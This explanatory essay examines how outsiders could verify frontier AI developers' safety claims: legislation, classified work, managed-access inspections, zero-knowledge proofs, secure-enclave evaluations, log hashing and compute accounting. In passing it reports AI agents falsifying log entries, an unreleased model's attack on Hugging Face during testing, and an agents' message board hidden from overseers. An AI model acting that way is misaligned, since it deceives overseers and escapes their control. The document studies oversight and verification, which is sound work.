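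The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the government could raise this threshold but not lower it. If methods kept improving at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, in two years a company could match a model trained today at the threshold using an eighth of the computing power, and the bill would not cover the new model.

The standard that verifiers would apply is also generous, because it accepts a company's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who expects a model to cure several diseases could accept a very high risk of catastrophe, and a verifier would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

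As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from setting their own rules for transparency, audits and incident reports, to displace laws such as SB 53. It would have left general laws alone, so Bonta could presumably still have brought his suit. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep stronger state laws in force.

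The bill had not become law by 1 December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses from January, so her revisions probably matter more than the original text.

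Other bills overlook internal models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, two members of the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack involved an unreleased model and began in a test. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make companies give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, but that would do little about models they never release.

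### When the work is classified

AI companies also work for the government. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had already built versions of Claude for classified use, which it said refuse less often when they handle classified material. That makes sense for intelligence analysts, but outsiders would particularly like to test a model that refuses less.

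Once a project is classified, the government, not the company, decides who may check it, by granting both the clearance and the need to know that access requires. Inside the company, usually only a few executives, a security officer and the project's staff have access. Directors who don't need it can formally exclude themselves by a board resolution. A director with a clearance, perhaps a retired general such as Nakasone at OpenAI, may learn that a test went badly but be unable to tell the rest of the board why he or she is worried.

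Safety staff may also lose access. With narrow exceptions, the US government gives clearances only to citizens, but AI companies employ researchers from all over the world, so the engineer who knows a model's faults best might not be allowed to see what it does in classified use. A stricter rule for nuclear weapons makes information about their design secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. A company that tested whether its model could design a warhead might therefore not be allowed to read the model's answer.

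The AI laws have the same limit. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company would still have to report on its ordinary internal use of the same underlying model. But neither the Californian office that receives those reports nor an embedded evaluator from METR has a right to learn what a special version does for an intelligence agency.

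The remaining overseers are those with security clearances, including the agency's inspector general, congressional auditors and the committees that hear about special access programmes. They have legal powers that METR lacks, but few of them know how to test whether a model hides its reasoning. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about the clearances, but the government is short of experts, because many of the people who best understand these models work for AI companies and small non-profits.

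The government could give some outside evaluators clearances in advance, since background checks can take months. But an evaluator with a clearance accepts a lifelong duty of secrecy and can report alarming findings only to other people with the right clearance. She would be in the same position as the eight members of Congress, with better technical knowledge but no vote on the budget. The government could reduce this problem by publishing how many AI systems it uses in classified work and how many of those have been tested by someone outside the programme. Legislators could use these numbers to decide whether to ask for a briefing, and foreign spies would learn very little from them.

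## Checking a claim without revealing the secret

Clearances and closed hearings reduce the conflict between secrecy and oversight by limiting who learns a secret. Another way is to limit what the checker has to learn. If a laboratory claims that a building contains no nerve gas, an inspector has to check that, but she doesn't need to know what else is inside. Diplomats have written rules for such inspections, and physicists and computer scientists have looked for ways to make them depend less on trust.

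### Managed access

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the treaty on biological weapons that the Soviet Union broke, has its own inspectors. A member state that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, this can take place at any facility, whether or not the suspected state has declared it. The host has to let the inspectors in, but it can negotiate over what they see once they are inside. This is called managed access, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the steps:

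1. The accusing state names the site and the violation it suspects. The host learns which site it is at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due in the country.
2. The host takes the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. They can then film the exits, search departing lorries, and take air and soil samples around the perimeter. They can't search people or private cars.
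3. The host gives them a map of every structure and points out anything it considers sensitive and unrelated to the suspicion. The inspectors then write a plan that lists the areas they want to enter.
4. The two sides negotiate over each place. The host has to give access to the site within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country.

The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It can also restrict them to a certain number of buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones. In exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

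The inspectors can still demand as much access as the host's constitution allows. If the host holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must not use these protections to hide a violation.

This last duty separates managed access from what Theranos did. Theranos staff covered bulletin boards with paper before an inspection. A host under the treaty may do the same, but must also persuade the inspectors that whatever is under the paper has nothing to do with their suspicion.

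The same duty would be useful in AI. Under a rule like the treaty's, Anthropic could keep withholding its models' architecture from METR, but would have to offer another way to check whether people can read a model's reasoning. For example, it could offer a test of whether the written reasoning matches what the model does.

Random selection would also work well. Suppose a company says that its safety team reviewed all 400 of its training runs last year, but 40 had no review. An inspector who picks 20 runs at random and asks only for their dated reviews has about an 88% chance of finding at least one run without a review. She learns nothing about the other 380 runs, and very little about the methods used in the 20.

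It is unclear how well managed access would work against a determined host. "Every reasonable effort" is a vague standard. No state had requested a challenge inspection when *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the idea "uncharted territory". The timetable is also too slow for AI. Chemicals leave traces in soil and pipes, but in 108 hours an engineer could delete a model or send it to another country electronically. An AI inspector would need the company to freeze its logs and stored models as soon as she arrived.

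### Two cups of marbles

Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a harder problem because the object they want to examine is the secret. Arms treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided this problem by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. But if a future treaty covered warheads in storage, inspectors would have to tell real ones from dummies, and a measurement good enough to do that could also reveal the design.

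One older solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host fears that the device might record more than it displays, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it, since it probably stays in the host's country between visits.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed never measuring the secret in the first place. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling her anything else. They explain the idea with a game, which Portside's *A New Way to Verify Nuclear Weapons, With Math* quotes in full. Alice, the host, has two cups. She claims that both contain the same number of marbles, *X*, which is somewhere between 1 and 100, but she doesn't want Bob, the inspector, to know the number. They proceed as follows:

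1. Alice prepares two buckets and says that each contains 100 − *X* marbles.
2. Bob chooses at random which cup goes into which bucket.
3. They pour the marbles, and Bob counts what is in each bucket.

If Alice is honest, Bob finds 100 marbles in each bucket. He would find 100 whether *X* was 12 or 70, so he learns nothing about *X*.

Suppose Alice is lying, and the cups contain 40 and 45 marbles. She can put 60 in one bucket and 55 in the other and hope that Bob matches them the right way round. If he does, both totals are 100 and she gets away with it. If he swaps the cups, he counts 95 and 105. She can't prepare buckets that work both ways, so Bob catches her at least half the time. If they play five times with fresh buckets, her chance of escaping every time is at most (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so Bob catches her about 97% of the time. After ten rounds, he catches her about 99.9% of the time.

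Bob's choice has to be unpredictable and come after Alice has filled the buckets. If she knew it in advance, she could cheat in every round.

With warheads, neutron counts replace the marbles. The inspector has a reference warhead she trusts and another she wants to check. In slides by Glaser (2015), the host secretly loads sets of detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead's image, which corresponds to the 100 − *X* marbles. The inspector decides which set goes behind which warhead, and the host then fires neutrons through both. If the warheads match, the image and its negative add up to the same featureless result on both sets, apart from random noise. The inspector can then examine the detectors as closely as she likes, because they have never held the image by itself.

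The same three researchers had simulated a related design in 2012, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. The simulated inspection detected both the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues later ran a physical test, using aluminium and steel cubes instead of a warhead. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes the test as a successor to the 2014 proposal. Popular Science's *How To Detect Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Their Secrets* reports that the system could tell the correct arrangement of cubes from false ones without revealing what that arrangement was.

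The method proves only that two objects are practically identical. If the reference warhead is a dummy, every identical dummy will pass. Inspectors therefore need to get one genuine warhead by other means, perhaps by choosing it at random from missiles on duty, where a country is unlikely to keep fakes. Before the test with metal cubes, Glaser told Princeton University that the idea worked in theory but that he didn't know whether real equipment would be sensitive enough to detect violations. Testing metal cubes could only partly resolve that doubt, because they are much simpler than a warhead.

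### Tests inside a sealed chip

In AI evaluations, the developer wants to protect its weights and the evaluator wants to protect her test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training may get a misleadingly high score. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements are particularly bad at protecting the evaluator. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

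Their solution is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even its owner can't look into. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down. It also computes a hash of the software running in the enclave, a short string of characters that identifies the software because changing even one character of it gives a completely different hash. The chip signs the hash with a secret key built in at the factory, and the manufacturer vouches for the signature.

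In a double-blind evaluation, the developer and the evaluator both check this signature before sending anything to the enclave. The developer then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. Both must approve the code before it runs. Afterwards the enclave releases the result to whichever party they agreed on, and shuts down.

If everything works, this proves that a genuine chip ran the agreed software on the material the two sides supplied, and that neither side obtained the other's material. It doesn't prove that the developer supplied the right model. An evaluator who can't see the weights can't tell from this test alone whether they belong to the model that customers or the company's own engineers use.

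In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried an early version, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of biology questions as harmless stand-ins. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test took 28 minutes. The computers needed about one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. No model had processed these questions before. AVERI's staff judged the model's answers, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test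 with its own questions.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, a figure they take from the chip maker Nvidia. As in 2024, the work mainly took people's time, but here they spent it on legal agreements and code review. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes nearly a decade of work by more than 400 contributors to build the software.

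This is the closest any of these methods has come to a frontier model. But Flash Lite is a small model, already old by late 2026, and the test ran on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips, and spreading an enclave over a cluster is planned but has not yet been done.

The pilot also had acknowledged gaps. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that outsiders could check, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave is supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer conspire, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect that attackers can break current versions of this technology. Half of the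 pilot's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, so a serious attempt by outsiders to break the system would be a valuable next step.

None of this suggests that Google cheated. The arrangement is probably much better than sending the questions to Google and trusting it not to keep them. But an inspector who suspects a company of lying could not yet rely on it.

### Fixing the record in advance

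A commitment fixes a document's contents without revealing them. For example, a company can publish the hash of a file today and keep the file secret. If an investigator obtains the file two years later, she can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, nobody has changed the file since.

Publishing a hash of a large file takes little effort and reveals practically nothing about its contents. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed, and it may have been false or incomplete from the start. Suppose OpenAI had published a hash of its agents' activity logs every night in the summer of 2026. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could then have ruled out later changes to those logs. The logs would still have contained the "spoofed" commands, because the agents had falsified those before the logs could be hashed. The company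 would also have had to keep the logs, since nobody can reconstruct a deleted log from its hash.

Commitments can also fill the gap in the Google pilot. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests in an enclave that computed separate hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The enclave then signed a statement linking all three hashes to the result, for publication in a public log. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. A match proves that the person is using the same model that got the published score. Regulators could use this check to find out whether a company had retrained a model after its safety test.

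Schnabl and colleagues tried this only on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Processing 100,000 tokens in an enclave on ordinary processors cost $5.80. It would have cost $2.61 on the same processors without an enclave, and 12 cents on a graphics chip. They expect that suitable graphics chips could bring the extra cost down to about five times the normal price. A pure zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they note that such proofs are still orders of magnitude slower for AI models.

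Checking only a few steps of a computation needs less computing power. The company commits to its intermediate results by publishing hashes of them, and an auditor then picks some steps at random and repeats them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this to the fine-tuning of models, partly because running the whole job in an enclave is impractical for large ones. If a company had falsified 1% of the steps, an auditor who repeated 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of catching it. If it had falsified only one step in a million, the auditor would almost certainly miss it. This is a serious weakness because a few poisoned examples can be enough to corrupt a model.

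### Accounting for the chips

Both methods apply to models that the inspector already knows about. Compute accounting is meant to help find the others. It relies on a building full of chips being much harder to hide than a file. Baker and colleagues wrote mainly about agreements between countries, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many such methods would also work for domestic rules.

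A company would first declare, in confidence, which large clusters it has and what it used them for. Inspectors would then check whether the declarations are accurate and complete. To check accuracy, they could repeat parts of a declared training run on a small cluster that both sides trust and compare the results. To check completeness, they could use power meters or devices that record traffic between chips to see whether the declared work accounts for all the activity.

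Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and meters them for 90 days, which gives 900,000 chip-days. Its declared work accounts for 700,000. The missing 200,000 chip-days equal about 2,200 chips running for the whole period. Those chips may have been idle or broken, which the power records should show. If they were drawing full power, the company has to explain what they were doing.

At best, this proves that the company's known data centres ran no undeclared job larger than the meters' margin of error. If that margin is 5% in this invented example, a project using 500 chips could go undetected. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and aim to detect only projects that use thousands of chips. The meters would also miss an undeclared data centre, so inspectors would have to find it by other means, such as intelligence or a whistleblower.

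Nobody has yet tried the full system on a frontier developer. When Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, many of the devices did not exist, and others had not been tested against a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues give no total cost, but companies would need sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and separate clusters for the checks. They also warn that such monitoring could leak secrets and give too much power to whoever controls it. It would probably be easier to start with electricity bills and the companies' own scheduling records, which are less secure but already exist.

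### Questions nobody has asked

The main limit of these methods is that someone has to think of the question first, and many scandals came from facts that nobody had thought to ask about. If an evaluator had tested Anthropic's biological filters in a secure enclave in the autumn of 2025, she might well have obtained a valid proof that they worked. The filters would still have been off on the feedback platforms, which neither she nor Anthropic's risk team had thought of.

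The Chemical Weapons Convention makes this limit a rule. Inspectors may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and they must discard any they collect by accident. If they were looking for nerve gas and discovered that doctors at the site were injecting patients with plutonium, they would have to leave it out of their records. States probably wouldn't admit inspectors on broader terms, but the rule protects embarrassing secrets as well as legitimate ones.

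Compute accounting is a partial exception. An inspector who finds a large unexplained use of chips learns that there is something she doesn't know about, even if she had no particular suspicion. But compute accounting would not have revealed the agents' message board at OpenAI, because the company could have truthfully declared the chips involved as running a hacking test.

Supporters can reply that these methods would free people for open-ended work. If software could confirm every week that the tested model was the one in use and that nobody had altered the logs, METR's team at Anthropic could talk to engineers and follow up anything that seemed odd instead of checking those things themselves. Baker and colleagues would also keep people involved. Three of their six ways to verify an agreement are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, and they consider the first two relatively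 simple to introduce.

This is a good argument, but it is still about the future. In both trials of double-blind evaluation, the main requirement was people's time, and a small non-profit may have no cryptographers to spare. Later evaluations should take less time if they can reuse the same software and contracts. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

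A company might also offer proofs instead of access, telling an evaluator that she no longer needs to read internal messages because the hashes match and the chips are accounted for. Evaluators should therefore secure a contractual right to interview staff and search records before they agree to automated checks.
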